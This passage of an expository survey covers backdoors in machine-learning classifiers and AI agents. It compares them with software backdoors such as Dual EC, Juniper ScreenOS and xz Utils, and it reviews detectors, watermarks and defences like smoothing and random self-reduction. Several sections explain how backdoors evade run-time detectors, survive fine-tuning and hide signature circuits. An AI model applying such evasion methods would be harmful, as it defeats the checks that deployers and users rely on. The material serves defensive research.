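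This takes about as long as running the tree once, and the defender needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it relies on how the function computes its answer. They don't know whether a similar method works for shallow circuits. One obstacle is a formula, found by Thomas Read, that gives the wrong answer on just one input, even though each of its gates receives only common combinations of values. A defender who looked for unusual activity at individual gates would miss that input.

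### Run-time detectors

Practical run-time detectors examine each input as it arrives, and many look for the properties that make a key easy to reuse. STRIP, one of the best known, blends the incoming image with several clean ones and flags it if the predicted label stays the same. Blending usually changes the label of an ordinary image, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same label.

STRIP works well when the trigger survives being blended with other inputs. *When the World Lies* (2026) tested it on a control system that plans its actions with a learned model of its surroundings. STRIP achieved an AUC of 1.00 for a patch trigger, but only 0.72 for a trigger added across the whole image. Comparing the system's internal features instead of its chosen actions raised the second score to 1.00. It also took much less time than the original test, which was too slow for real-time control.

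Results for sound are similar. In *STEP* (2026), STRIP scored at least 0.99 when the trigger was an added tone or natural sound, and about 0.76 on two attacks that transform the whole recording. SCALE-UP, which multiplies an input's values and checks whether the label stays the same, did no better than chance on any of the seven attacks.

STRIP would probably miss a signature backdoor too. Blending destroys the signature, so the classifier treats the blended input like any other. A signature works only for the input it was made for, which is also why Snoogle's customers can't copy one another's profiles.

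Other detectors follow an input through the network. TED checks at every layer whether the input's features stay close to those of clean images with the same label. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that TED's AUC fell below 0.7 on small photos when the defender had fewer than 100 clean images. Their version also measures how widely clean features normally spread and penalises inputs that fall outside that range. It was nearly perfect with only five clean images per class. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) also try to correct suspicious inputs. They assume that a trigger shifts the features in a repeatable direction, and they reverse the shift. A signature circuit that sits beside the network and replaces its output need not cause that shift.

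Attackers can also design backdoors to evade a known detector. *TED-LaST* (2025) notes that attackers can make images containing the trigger respond to STRIP's blending much as clean images do. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) calls run-time monitoring "a layer, not a fix", partly because triggers made of several separate parts can evade it.

In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (November 2026) describe a detector for agents that receive an instruction and a screenshot and then click somewhere on the screen. The detector tests what is controlling the agent's decision. It changes the instruction to see whether the agent's internal state changes with it, and blurs parts of the screen to see whether one of them has an unusually large effect. An alarm identifies the suspicious part, so if the trigger is a patch, the defender may get a copy of the key.

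Kou and colleagues planted five kinds of backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter model. The detector STRIP caught about 94% of the instances with a fixed corner patch, at a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. A simpler detector, which flags unusual internal states, also worked on that patch but failed when the patch appeared in random places and the agent clicked on it. Their own method detected all five kinds more consistently, although they chose its scoring formula after seeing these attacks.

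The method guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1% per step on screens like those used for calibration. An agent that takes 500 steps a day could still interrupt its operator with an average of five false alarms a day. A pop-up can also mislead an agent that has no backdoor, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone planted one. The method misses a trigger if the agent still responds normally to changed instructions and blurring any one part of the screen has little effect. The closest case in the tests was a faint pattern across the whole screen, which the attacker had trained the agent to obey only until the instruction changed.

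## Secret keys in other backdoors, in watermarks and in passwords

Chen and colleagues compare their backdoor key to the password that opens a backdoor in ordinary software. Some software backdoors have keys that are much harder to steal than a password, and honest developers use similar methods to prove that a model is theirs. These cases can be compared by where the secret is, what the defender can inspect, whether one observed use reveals the key, and whether anyone can revoke the key (make it stop working).

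### Hard-coded passwords and Kerckhoffs's principle

The user knows an ordinary password, and the server stores only a hash of it. Someone who watches the user type the password can copy it, but the user can then choose a new one. A hard-coded password is part of the program and is the same in every copy. Anyone who has the program can look for the password, and changing it requires a new version of the software.

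In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. The code included a password that gave full control of a device to anyone who also knew a valid username. Threatpost reported that the password was made to look like debugging code. It had been in official releases since at least April 2013. After the announcement, the security company Fox-IT found the password in six hours, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015). About 26,000 NetScreen devices had a login service open to the internet at the time, though some may not have run an affected version.

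The password stayed secret for more than two and a half years because nobody outside had looked for it. Cryptographers try not to rely on that. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from the 19th century, a system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". A hard-coded password and the checksum backdoor both fail this standard because the key is part of the system.

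Kerckhoffs was concerned with who can get past a system's security. A backdoor's owner also wants to hide that the backdoor exists, which is harder. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues meets Kerckhoffs's standard for use, because reading the whole model doesn't help anyone without the key produce the signatures that activate the backdoor. Their random-features backdoor meets the standard for detection, because a defender may know exactly how Snoogle rigs random weights and still be unable to tell whether it rigged the weights of a given model.

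### Kleptography

In 1996, Adam Young and Moti Yung presented a way to build a backdoor that only its author can use, even after someone has taken the product apart. They named the idea in *Kleptography* (Young and Yung, 1997).

A backdoor can be hidden in a device that generates keys for RSA, a widely used encryption system. An RSA public key is the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who learns one of the primes can decrypt the owner's messages. A dishonest manufacturer can make the device encrypt one prime with the manufacturer's own public key and hide the result among the digits of the user's public key. The user then unknowingly publishes the encrypted prime. An engineer who opens the device can see exactly how the theft works but can't read any of the stolen primes without the manufacturer's private key.

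Signature backdoors divide keys in the same way. *SoK* (Yeh, 2025), a survey of such attacks, describes a second wave of research that began in 2014, after leaked documents raised suspicions about Dual EC, a random number generator.

### Dual EC, a standard with a possible trapdoor

Encryption software needs random numbers for its keys. A generator such as Dual EC stretches a secret starting number, its state, into a long stream of numbers that outsiders should not be able to predict. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included Dual EC in a standard in 2006.

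Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to work backwards from the result to the number. The standard specifies two points, P and Q. If the state is s, the generator computes

output = x(s·Q), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(s·P)

where x(·) is the first coordinate of a point, a number of 256 bits.

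The curve guarantees that some number e satisfies P = e·Q. Someone who knows e can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. About half of them correspond to points on the curve. The right one is the point R = s·Q (or its mirror image, which works equally well), and

e·R = e·s·Q = s·(e·Q) = s·P

This gives the next state, and with it every later output.

*On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, a 2007 conference presentation by Shumow and Ferguson of Microsoft, demonstrated the attack. They didn't know e for the official Q, so they made their own Q by multiplying P by a random number, from which e is easy to calculate. They then used two further bytes of output to eliminate wrong candidates. In every experiment, 32 bytes were enough to identify the state. They may have been a little lucky, because with about 32,768 candidates, each with a 1 in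 65,536 chance of matching two bytes, a wrong one should survive in roughly four attempts out of ten. An attacker might sometimes need a few more bytes.

Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that the standard didn't explain where Q came from, so nobody could tell whether its designer knew e. They added that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* notes that others had already seen the same attack but had not drawn public attention to it.

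Cryptography Engineering's *on juniper backdoor* (2015) attributes the official Q in Dual EC to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nobody outside the agency has been able to determine how it generated Q, but documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 are strong evidence that it may have done so maliciously. NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC that year.

Examining Q could not have settled the matter, because multiplying P by a random number produces every point on the curve with the same probability as an honest random draw. With unlimited computing time, a defender could work out e, but not whether anyone had known it beforehand. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that the symmetry of such number-theoretic constructions makes a perfect match possible, whereas their own rigged tables differ slightly from honest ones.

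Cryptographers can avoid this suspicion by deriving constants from something familiar, such as the first digits of π, which leaves them little room to hide anything. Shumow and Ferguson suggested generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator and withholding about half the bits of each output rather than only 16 bits.

The holder of e also only needs to listen to network traffic, so the victim never receives anything unusual, whereas Snoogle has to submit an altered application.

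### How the lock at Juniper changed hands

Juniper had used Dual EC in ScreenOS since 2008. In 2013, after the Snowden leaks, it told customers that this was safe because it had generated its own Q and used Dual EC only to supply a second generator, which produced the numbers that ScreenOS used. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, examined dozens of versions of the software and found that neither reason held up.

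A unique Q protects customers only if nobody knows the matching e, and Juniper never explained how it had chosen its Q. In the default configuration, the second generator never ran, because the routine that called Dual EC left a shared counter at 32, the value at which the second generator's loop stops. ScreenOS therefore used raw output from Dual EC. The same 2008 release also lengthened the random values that a device sends openly when it sets up an encrypted connection, from 20 bytes to 32. The attack is feasible only with about 26 bytes or more.

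In 2012, someone who had gained access to Juniper's source code replaced Q with a different point. They also updated the expected answer in the software's self-test and seem to have changed nothing else in the generator. If anyone had been able to decrypt the traffic using Juniper's original Q, they lost that ability, and the intruder presumably gained it. Juniper distributed the intruder's Q in official releases until December 2015.

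To check that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device and installed a Q for which they knew the secret number. They set up three encrypted connections and decrypted each using only its own packets.

The NSA calls a weakness that only it can exploit NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Governments that want access to encrypted messages have often proposed such systems, and the debate has mostly been about whether officials can keep the key safe. At Juniper, nobody needed to steal a key, because changing a public constant was enough to make a different key work. The mathematics restricts the backdoor to whoever holds the secret that matches the constant, but it doesn't prevent someone from replacing the constant.

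Building such a backdoor from scratch would have required several conspicuous changes to the software, but the mechanism was already there, so the intruder in 2012 needed only a small one. Testing couldn't reveal the change because the output looked equally random with either Q. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS had not noticed that the second generator never ran. Juniper first restored its old, unexplained Q, and agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the research.

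An intruder at the bank could take over Snoogle's signature backdoor in the same way, by finding the verification circuit and replacing Snoogle's public key with their own. The classifier would score exactly the same on the bank's tests, and Snoogle might learn about the change only when customers complained that their cleaned profiles no longer worked.

### The xz Utils backdoor

In March 2024, a developer named Freund noticed that remote logins on his Linux systems were using too much processor time. He traced the problem to xz Utils, a package of compression software, and reported it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Several Linux distributions load the package's library into the program that handles remote logins. With the new version of xz Utils installed, a rejected login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. A tool that checks programs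 for memory errors had also been producing unexplained warnings.

Someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils. Most of it was in two files that looked like test data. The line that started its installation was not in the public source repository, only in the release archives that Linux distributions use to build the package. The backdoor also stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools.

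Patrakov (2024) replied on the same mailing list with a preliminary analysis by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda. An attacker tries to log in with a certificate that has a command hidden in one of its fields. The backdoor decrypts the command and checks a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the server runs the command. Otherwise, the login attempt continues as usual. The signature also covers the server's identifying key, so a copied signature would not work on another server.

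This is very close to the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, who make each signature valid for only one input. Securelist reports that the attackers hid the public key among the library's machine instructions. Researchers extracted the key, but they can use it only to check the attackers' signatures, not to make their own. Valsorda also concluded that nobody could write a reliable network scanner for affected servers, because a server with the backdoor responds normally to anyone without the signing key.

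Freund found the backdoor by noticing the delay, without finding the key or seeing anyone use it. The slow step was a search through the server's tables of function names, which the backdoor ran as the server started up, whether or not anyone was using the key. When Freund published his report, he hadn't yet worked out what the code was checking for.

Valsorda remarked that the discovery also depended on luck. The affected versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux. Distributions could revoke the key by returning to an older version of the library, and the attackers could not issue a new one without getting another release accepted.

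A delay might also expose a signature circuit in a classifier. The random-features backdoor uses rigged random weights, which require no extra computation, so a bank could not detect it by timing the classifier, even if it had an honestly trained one for comparison.

### Watermarks made from trigger sets

Developers can also plant a backdoor in their own model as a watermark, so that they can later prove the model is theirs. Unlike in an attack, the key holder is then the honest party, and the person inspecting the model may be a thief who wants to find and remove the watermark.

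Adi, Baum and colleagues published one of the first schemes of this kind in 2018. The owner chooses a secret set of images, gives them wrong labels, and trains the model to reproduce those labels. If a competitor's service later makes the same mistakes, it is probably running a copy. With 100 images and random labels from ten classes, an unrelated model would match about ten by chance. Even if a thief erased half of these mistakes, 50 matches would remain, and an unrelated model would produce that many less than once in 10²³ attempts.

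Thieves can remove such a watermark in two main ways. One is to fine-tune the model on new data until it no longer gives the secret images their wrong labels. The other is distillation, which means training a new model on the stolen model's answers to ordinary images. The new model learns the task but may not learn the wrong labels, because its training data doesn't include the secret images. Ngo and colleagues list several later schemes designed to make the watermarks last longer.

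Anyone can falsely claim to own a model by searching it for adversarial examples and presenting them as a secret trigger set. The real owner therefore needs evidence that they chose their trigger images before releasing the model, such as a hash of the set deposited with a third party on a known date.

Proving ownership also uses up the images, because the thief sees them as queries and can then block them or train the model to label them correctly. A careful owner would plant several sets and show only one set at a time.

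### Watermarks with signatures

Ngo and colleagues place a signature verifier beside the network, as they do in their attack. Fine-tuning the network does not affect the verifier, so this avoids the problem of forgetting. The owner signs each image in the trigger set and gives the images and signatures to an independent auditor. When a query includes a valid signature, the verifier replaces the network's answer with the secret label.

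The test used 100 images of handwritten digits. With valid signatures, the model returned all 100 secret labels. Without them, it returned 14 if trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and none if trained on ImageNet, which is about what chance would produce in each case. The auditor can use this difference to expose a false claim based on adversarial examples, because those would work with or without a signature.

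The scheme's weakness is that a thief who has the files can delete the verifier. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme requires black-box access, but in their own scenario the thief obtains the model through malware or an insider, which would normally provide the files. Such a thief could even replace the owner's public key with their own, as the Juniper intruder did, and pass the audit. Distillation also still works, and Ngo and colleagues suggest countering it by limiting the number of queries or admitting only authorised users.

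Their system for authorised users gives useless answers to anyone without a valid key. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.26% with the right key and 9.91% with a wrong one. But users have to submit their signing key with their images, and the system signs for them. The key is then no safer than a password, since whoever runs the service can copy it. Users could avoid this by signing on their own computers.

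A third application identifies whoever leaked a model. Each of 100 users receives a copy with a different list of secret labels for the same 100 images. Every copy matched all the labels on its own list. On CIFAR-10, a copy matched an average of 10% of the labels on another user's list, and never more than 23%. The model's owner can therefore tell which user received a leaked copy, provided that the leaker hasn't removed the verifier.

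### Proving ownership without giving away the key

Bogdanov and colleagues propose using their planted vector z to prove who trained a model. The claimant reveals z, and anyone can then check the claim by comparing the model's outputs for z and for an all-zero input.

The claimant can do this only once, because everyone who sees z can then present it as their own just as convincingly. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because the claimant never reveals z.

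To see how such a proof works, suppose someone wants to prove that they know the secret number behind Dual EC, the e for which P = e·Q.

1. The prover picks a random number k and sends the point K = k·Q.
2. The checker tosses a coin and asks for either k or k + e.
3. The checker multiplies the answer by Q. The result should be K if they asked for k, and K + P if they asked for k + e.

Anyone who can answer both questions can subtract one answer from the other to get e. Someone who doesn't know e can therefore prepare for only one question, and fails half the time. Their chance of passing 40 rounds in a row is less than one in a trillion. The checker learns nothing about e, because k and k + e each look like a random number and the prover never reveals both for the same k. A recording wouldn't convince anyone else, since two people could stage one by agreeing on the coin tosses in advance.

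For a neural network, the prover would show that they know a z that passes the test with two inputs. The owner could then prove ownership many times, and Bogdanov and colleagues state that seeing all the earlier proofs would not help anyone make a new one. An outsider could still replay an old proof if it were a single message, so the checker should ask for a new one that includes, say, the date and the claimant's name.

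Their theorem covers forging a proof but not removing the mark, which a thief with the weights could probably do. In the earlier example, the first layer has 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs. Suppose the check allows products of up to 0.1. The thief picks a new random vector and shifts each first-layer weight by about 0.01, roughly 1% of its typical size, so that the layer cancels the new vector. The classifier would hardly change. The thief's vector would now pass the check, but the products with the owner's vector would rise to around 1, so the owner's proof would fail. Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this, so the owner would need other evidence, such as a dated copy of the original weights.

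### Where the comparison with software breaks down

An investigator who suspects software usually has something to compare it with. Researchers found the changed constants in Juniper's code by comparing versions, and Freund could time a login with and without the new library. They also knew how the programs were supposed to behave. For example, a firewall should not accept a password its owner never set.

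A classifier has no such specification. The bank bought one because nobody could write down the right answer for every possible application. The weights have no correct values either, because honest training with different random numbers produces different weights. Dual EC is the closest software case, since nobody could say what Q should have been.

Classifiers also tolerate small changes to their inputs, so a user can hide a signature in those changes. Snoogle's customers can therefore send an application that looks normal, whereas the xz attackers had to send an unusual certificate.

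This tolerance makes it harder to limit control to the key holder. A correctly written login program has no second password that happens to work, so controlling the password means controlling access. A classifier may also have ordinary adversarial examples, so even a secure signature scheme can't guarantee that only the key holder can change its answers.

Revoking a key is also harder when the network has learned the backdoor from poisoned data, because the backdoor has no separate part to delete. A software company can delete a password check or replace a constant and leave everything else as it was. In the table's three rows on watermarks and ownership proofs, "defender" means the possible thief.

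| Key | Where the secret is | What the defender can inspect | Does one observed use give it away? | Can anyone revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary password | With the user | The stored hash | Yes | Yes, the user changes it |
| Hard-coded password | In every copy of the program | The program, password included | Yes | Yes, with a software update |
| Dual EC's secret number | With whoever generated Q, if they kept it | The whole generator, including Q | No, the attacker only listens | Yes, by replacing Q, but recorded traffic stays readable |
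| xz signing key | With the attacker | The library, including the public key | No | Yes, by removing the affected version |
| Photo or pattern learned from poisoned data | With the attacker, and roughly in the data and weights | The data, the weights or both | Usually | Only by retraining, and other triggers may survive |
| Checksum in a classifier | In the added circuit | The circuit, if the weights are open | Not the secret bits, but others can reuse the signs | Yes, by removing the circuit |
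| Signature backdoor in a classifier | With the attacker | The circuit and public key, if the weights are open | No, but it can expose the backdoor | Yes, by removing the circuit |
| Random-features backdoor | With the attacker, and hidden in the weights | All the weights | Yes, together with the original input | Yes, by redrawing the random layer and retraining |
| Planted vector in a random first layer | With the attacker, and hidden in the weights | All the weights | Yes, together with the original input | Yes, by redrawing the layer and retraining |
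| Trigger-set watermark | With the owner, and learned by the model | The model, if stolen | Yes, for the images shown | The owner can switch to unused images, and a thief may erase the mark |
| Signature watermark | With the owner | The verifier, if the thief has the files | No | A thief with the files can delete the verifier |
| Zero-knowledge ownership proof | With the owner, and hidden in the weights | All the weights, if stolen | No | A thief with the weights can probably disable it |

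## Defences that work without finding the key

A bank that can't find Snoogle's key, or even show that there is one, can still try to make the key useless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir. Washing removes germs that nobody can see, and does no harm if there are none. Choudhary and colleagues also call for defences of this kind, because they think detection can't keep up with backdoors like theirs.

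The bank can add noise to the inputs, retrain the weights, query the model indirectly, or take control of the training.

### Averaging over noisy copies

The bank could use randomised smoothing, which means making many copies of each application, adding a little random noise to each, running the classifier on all of them and averaging the answers. The noise would invalidate the signature on a signed application, because changing even one bit is enough to do so.

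In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a guarantee for models that return a number between −1 and 1. From the supplied model h, the bank computes

h̃(x) = the average of h(x + t)

where t adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d entries. For any two inputs x and y,

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (3.84/σ)·‖x − y‖

The noisy copies of x and of y form two clouds of points. If x and y are close compared with σ, the clouds overlap almost completely, so the average of h is almost the same over both. This holds for every h, even one that Snoogle designed maliciously.

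The bank can't average over every possible noisy copy, but it can estimate the average from a sample. About 1,060 copies give an estimate within 0.1 of the true average with 99% confidence, and about 106,000 give one within 0.01. These sample sizes don't depend on the size of the input or the network.

The guarantee is useful only if σ is much larger than the change the key makes, so the bank needs an upper limit on the size of that change. If Snoogle knows σ, it can design a backdoor that makes larger changes. It can also protect a signature with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that the backdoor can still recover the signature when the noise corrupts some of the bits.

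More noise also blurs real differences between applications. Suppose the true answer changes by at most L when the input moves a distance of 1, and the inputs are spread evenly over some region. Smoothing then raises the average error by at most 2Lσ√d.

Keeping this bound small limits the protection to very small changes in the input. Suppose the input has 10,000 entries between −1 and 1, and the true answer ranges from −1 to 1. No two inputs are more than 200 apart, so L is at least 0.01 and the bound on the extra error is at least 2σ. To keep the bound below 0.1, the bank must choose σ below 0.05. The theorem then guarantees that the answer moves by less than 1 only if the input changes by less than about 0.013. A direct calculation improves the constant from 3.84 to 0.8, which raises this limit to about 0.06. The random-features key in the earlier example with 10,000 entries has a length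 of 6.3, about 100 times the improved limit.

In practice, smoothing may reduce accuracy much less than the worst-case bound suggests. The bank can choose σ, keep the guarantee that nearby inputs get similar answers, and measure accuracy on its own validation data. The 2022 paper cites experiments suggesting that several ordinary networks stay accurate when smoothed.

Even so, smoothing doesn't stop the random-features backdoor. Adding the key s reverses the label of almost any input, including the noisy copies, so the average for x + s is almost exactly the negative of the average for x at every noise level. The theorem still holds, because with enough noise both averages are close to zero. But a bank that approves every application with a positive average would still approve the ones Snoogle had altered. If it treated averages near zero as undecided, it would get no decision on ordinary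 applications either.

Snoogle can also defeat smoothing with a backdoor that covers a whole neighbourhood of inputs. The 2024 paper gives the example of a tax authority that buys a classifier to decide which filings to audit, from a supplier that has built in a secret whitelist of favoured people. If the classifier gives the wrong answer on everything close to a favoured person's filing, all the noisy copies get the wrong answer too, while accuracy across the population hardly changes. The paper also cites a result that an attacker can defeat smoothing by poisoning the training data.

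### A network that gradient descent cannot change

The bank could change the weights instead of the inputs. It could fine-tune the network on clean examples, or prune neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, since the backdoor may depend on them.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can make any network immune to fine-tuning. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weight to reduce the error. If no tiny change in any single weight affects the network's output, the calculated effects are all zero and the weights never change.

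To make the backdoor survive further training, the attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a unit that outputs the majority of their yes-or-no answers. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy, and the other two still form a majority. Small changes to the majority unit's weights don't affect the output either. The new network gives the same answers as the original, is about three times as large and has one extra layer. Gradient descent leaves it exactly as it was, whatever data and error measure the bank uses.

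The theorem guarantees that the rewritten network resists gradient descent, but not that it looks normal. A bank that looked at the weights would have good reason to be suspicious, because an honest developer has no obvious reason to include three identical copies of everything, and gradient descent could not have trained a network that it can't change. Even without reading the weights, the bank could run one training step and see that no weights had changed. It could then cut out one copy, remove the yes-or-no threshold at the end, and fine-tune what was left.

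A signature backdoor resists fine-tuning. Someone who retrains the model without the signing key can't produce a valid signature, so the verification circuit rejects every training input. If the circuit ends in a ReLU or a threshold unit, its output stays at zero, and so does the gradient for the weights inside it.

Pruning might do better here, because it removes units that output zero on every clean input. Snoogle could avoid this by reversing the unit, so that it outputs 1 normally and 0 for a valid signature.

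The random-features key and the planted vector of Bogdanov and colleagues both act through the first layer, so they survive fine-tuning of the later layers. Retraining the first layer would weaken them, but these networks keep that layer fixed even without a backdoor. The 2022 paper leaves open whether an attacker could make an undetectable backdoor survive retraining of the whole network.

### How well retraining works on ordinary backdoors

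Fine-tuning removes many backdoors learned from poisoned data, but its success depends heavily on the set-up. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested fine-tuning on classifiers of small images with the BadNets patch trigger, and counted a backdoor as removed if the trigger afterwards worked at most 5% of the time.

On BackdoorBench, a standard benchmark, fine-tuning removed the backdoor in all 11 runs, and the trigger's success rate fell to about 1.5%. In the researchers' own set-up, which used a slightly different network and half the share of poisoned images, fine-tuning removed the backdoor in only one of eight runs, and the trigger still worked 37% of the time. A bank without the trigger couldn't measure its success rate, so it wouldn't know whether fine-tuning had worked. Fine-tuning was also unreliable against the backdoors that Choudhary and colleagues hid directly in the weights.

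Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much these defences reduce a classifier's accuracy. They applied each defence to a second classifier, which they had trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to give it a working backdoor. On the BadNets tests, fine-tuning lowered this clean classifier's accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while the most damaging of seven defences lowered it by 5.70. An eighth, which is meant to make the network unlearn suspicious examples, ruined 41 of 50 clean classifiers across several attacks.

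The loss of accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it, lowered a clean classifier's accuracy by 3.79 points with a clean set 1% the size of the training data, and by 0.28 points with clean data equal to the full training set.

Some published results assume information that a real defender wouldn't have. BackdoorBench sets the amount of pruning for one method, ANP, by checking how often the trigger still works, which requires having the trigger. With a rule that didn't need the trigger, the loss for a clean classifier rose from 2.49 points to 6.44.

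Other results make a defence appear to preserve accuracy, or even improve it. For three of the benchmark's 16 attacks, the settings never lowered the learning rate, the size of the training steps, as developers normally do towards the end of training. The resulting classifiers were less accurate than they should have been, and fine-tuning partly finished their training. For one of these attacks, fine-tuning and two related defences raised a clean classifier's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After the researchers corrected the setting, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. In two of the 48 defence papers they read in full, the claim that the method did not reduce accuracy relied on such results.

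### Random self-reduction

The defence that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2024 protects an answer by never running the model on the input the attacker prepared. It uses random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s, to replace that input with several random ones.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Suppose also that it is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 80. They run the program to get 37 + 80 = 17 and 45 − 80 = 65, then run it again to get 17 + 65 = 82. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, without having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

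An attacker chooses which inputs the model gets wrong, so the bank's queries have to meet a stricter condition. Each input the bank submits must be uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, whichever application the attacker has altered. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, each query then has only a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer.

The defence succeeds if the defended model gives practically the same answers whichever model Snoogle supplied, as long as that model was accurate enough. This definition doesn't involve keys or triggers. The bank can check the supplied model's accuracy with a sample of labelled examples. The only security assumption is about the data, which Snoogle doesn't control.

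### A linear example

Suppose the true answer is a linear function, such as a credit score that adds a fixed number of points for each unit of each feature. Along any straight line, a linear function changes at a constant rate, so its values at two points determine its value everywhere on the line. To score an application x*, the bank does the following:

1. Draw a random input x from the whole range of possible inputs.
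2. Draw another input x′ on the line that runs from x* through x, choosing the distance so that x′ is also an even draw from the whole range.
3. Run the model on x and x′, and work back along the line to x*.

If x and x′ are at distances r and r′ from x*, the estimate is

(1 − λ)·f(x) + λ·f(x′), where λ = r/(r − r′)

In an example with two features, the true score is 50 + 20x₁ + 10x₂. The application x* = (0.1, 0.2) should score 54, but the model would give it 90 because it is a backdoor instance. The bank draws x = (0.4, 0.6) and x′ = (0.55, 0.8), at distances of 0.5 and 0.75 from x*. The model gives them their correct scores, 64 and 69. Then λ = 0.5/(0.5 − 0.75) = −2, and the estimate is 3 × 64 − 2 × 69 = 54.

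The model might answer either query wrongly, so the bank repeats the procedure and takes the median of the estimates. It also discards pairs that are too close together, because extrapolating from them magnifies small errors. If the model is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, at most 32% of the remaining estimates are bad, and the median is reliable. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, and the procedure needs no labelled data.

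However, the model has to be very precise. With many features, most random points lie near the far edge of the range, so x and x′ are close to each other and far from x*. Small errors at x and x′ then become large errors at x*. For n features, the theorem requires the model to be 20n times as precise as the final answer. If the bank has 100 features and wants scores within 10 points of the truth, the model must be within 0.005 points on 99% of inputs.

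Snoogle can still control where the answer falls within that final margin, which might be enough to move a borderline customer over the threshold for a loan. An improved version removes any systematic push up or down by comparing the model with fresh labelled examples. It also reduces the growth in errors from a factor of n to n^0.9, or from 100 to about 63 for 100 features, ignoring constants. This version requires the noise in the genuine labels to be harmless, which rules out noise chosen by an attacker.

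### Which functions the proofs cover

For a polynomial of degree d, the bank queries d + 1 points on a line instead of two. Errors can then grow by a factor of around (nd²)ᵈ, where n is the number of features. With 100 features and degree 2, that factor is 160,000, ignoring constant factors.

The 2024 paper also gives a method for some functions of yes-or-no features, in which the bank rebuilds the whole classifier. Any function of such features can be written as a weighted sum of parities, each recording whether an odd or even number of some chosen features are "yes". The method applies if every non-zero weight has an absolute value of at least some number τ, as in shallow decision trees.

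The bank queries Snoogle's model to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from its own labelled data. Any model that is accurate enough almost certainly leads to the same list of parities, so Snoogle has practically no influence on the new classifier. For some of these functions, this method is much faster than any known way of learning the classifier from labelled data alone.

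But the accuracy requirement is strict. The supplied classifier's share of wrong answers must be at most (τ/12)². For decision trees of depth three, τ is 1/4, so the classifier can be wrong on only about one input in 2,300. For trees of depth ten, the limit is about one in 38 million.

All the proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over the whole range, but real loan applications are not. The linear method needs a model that returns a score, because a decision to approve or refuse isn't linear even when it depends on a linear score. If the bank knew that the scores were linear, it could learn the rule from not much more than n good examples, so the method would help mainly when labelled data are scarce.

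No method of this kind can work for every type of data. If the labels follow no pattern, the model's answers on some inputs reveal nothing about the others, so querying the model is no better than collecting the same number of labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether broader, more realistic classes of data have the structure the method needs.

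### Verified training and the source of randomness

A bank that hasn't yet bought a classifier can try to prevent a backdoor. The bank specifies the training algorithm and the data, and Snoogle returns the trained model with a cryptographic proof that it followed the instructions. If Snoogle had added a verification circuit or edited the weights afterwards, it couldn't produce a valid proof.

This isn't enough if Snoogle supplies the random numbers, because it can rig them and still follow the instructions exactly, as the random-features backdoor shows. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of this backdoor with no code that looks for a trigger. The weights alone cause the label to flip, so the computation contains no forbidden step for a proof to rule out.

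Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest three ways to close this gap. The bank can supply the random numbers itself, Snoogle can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together with a coin-flipping protocol, an idea from 1981.

In a simple version of such a protocol, the bank and Snoogle each choose a random string of bits. The shared result has a 1 wherever the strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If at least one party chooses at random, and neither knows the other's string when choosing, the result is random.

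Each party first publishes a hash of its string, which commits it to the string without revealing it. Otherwise, whoever chose second could pick a string that produced the result they wanted. Once both hashes are published, the parties reveal their strings and check them against the hashes. A party that dislikes the result might refuse to reveal its string, so the bank should treat a refusal as a failed contract rather than start again. With more than two servers, one honest server is enough. The result can be a short seed, which the training program expands into all the random numbers it needs.

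If the random numbers are generated honestly, Snoogle can't choose weights to fit a key and would have to find a key that fits the weights. For the random-features backdoor, such a key almost certainly doesn't exist if the network has many more neurons than input entries. For the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, vectors that would work as keys do exist, but Snoogle has no better way of finding one than any outsider.

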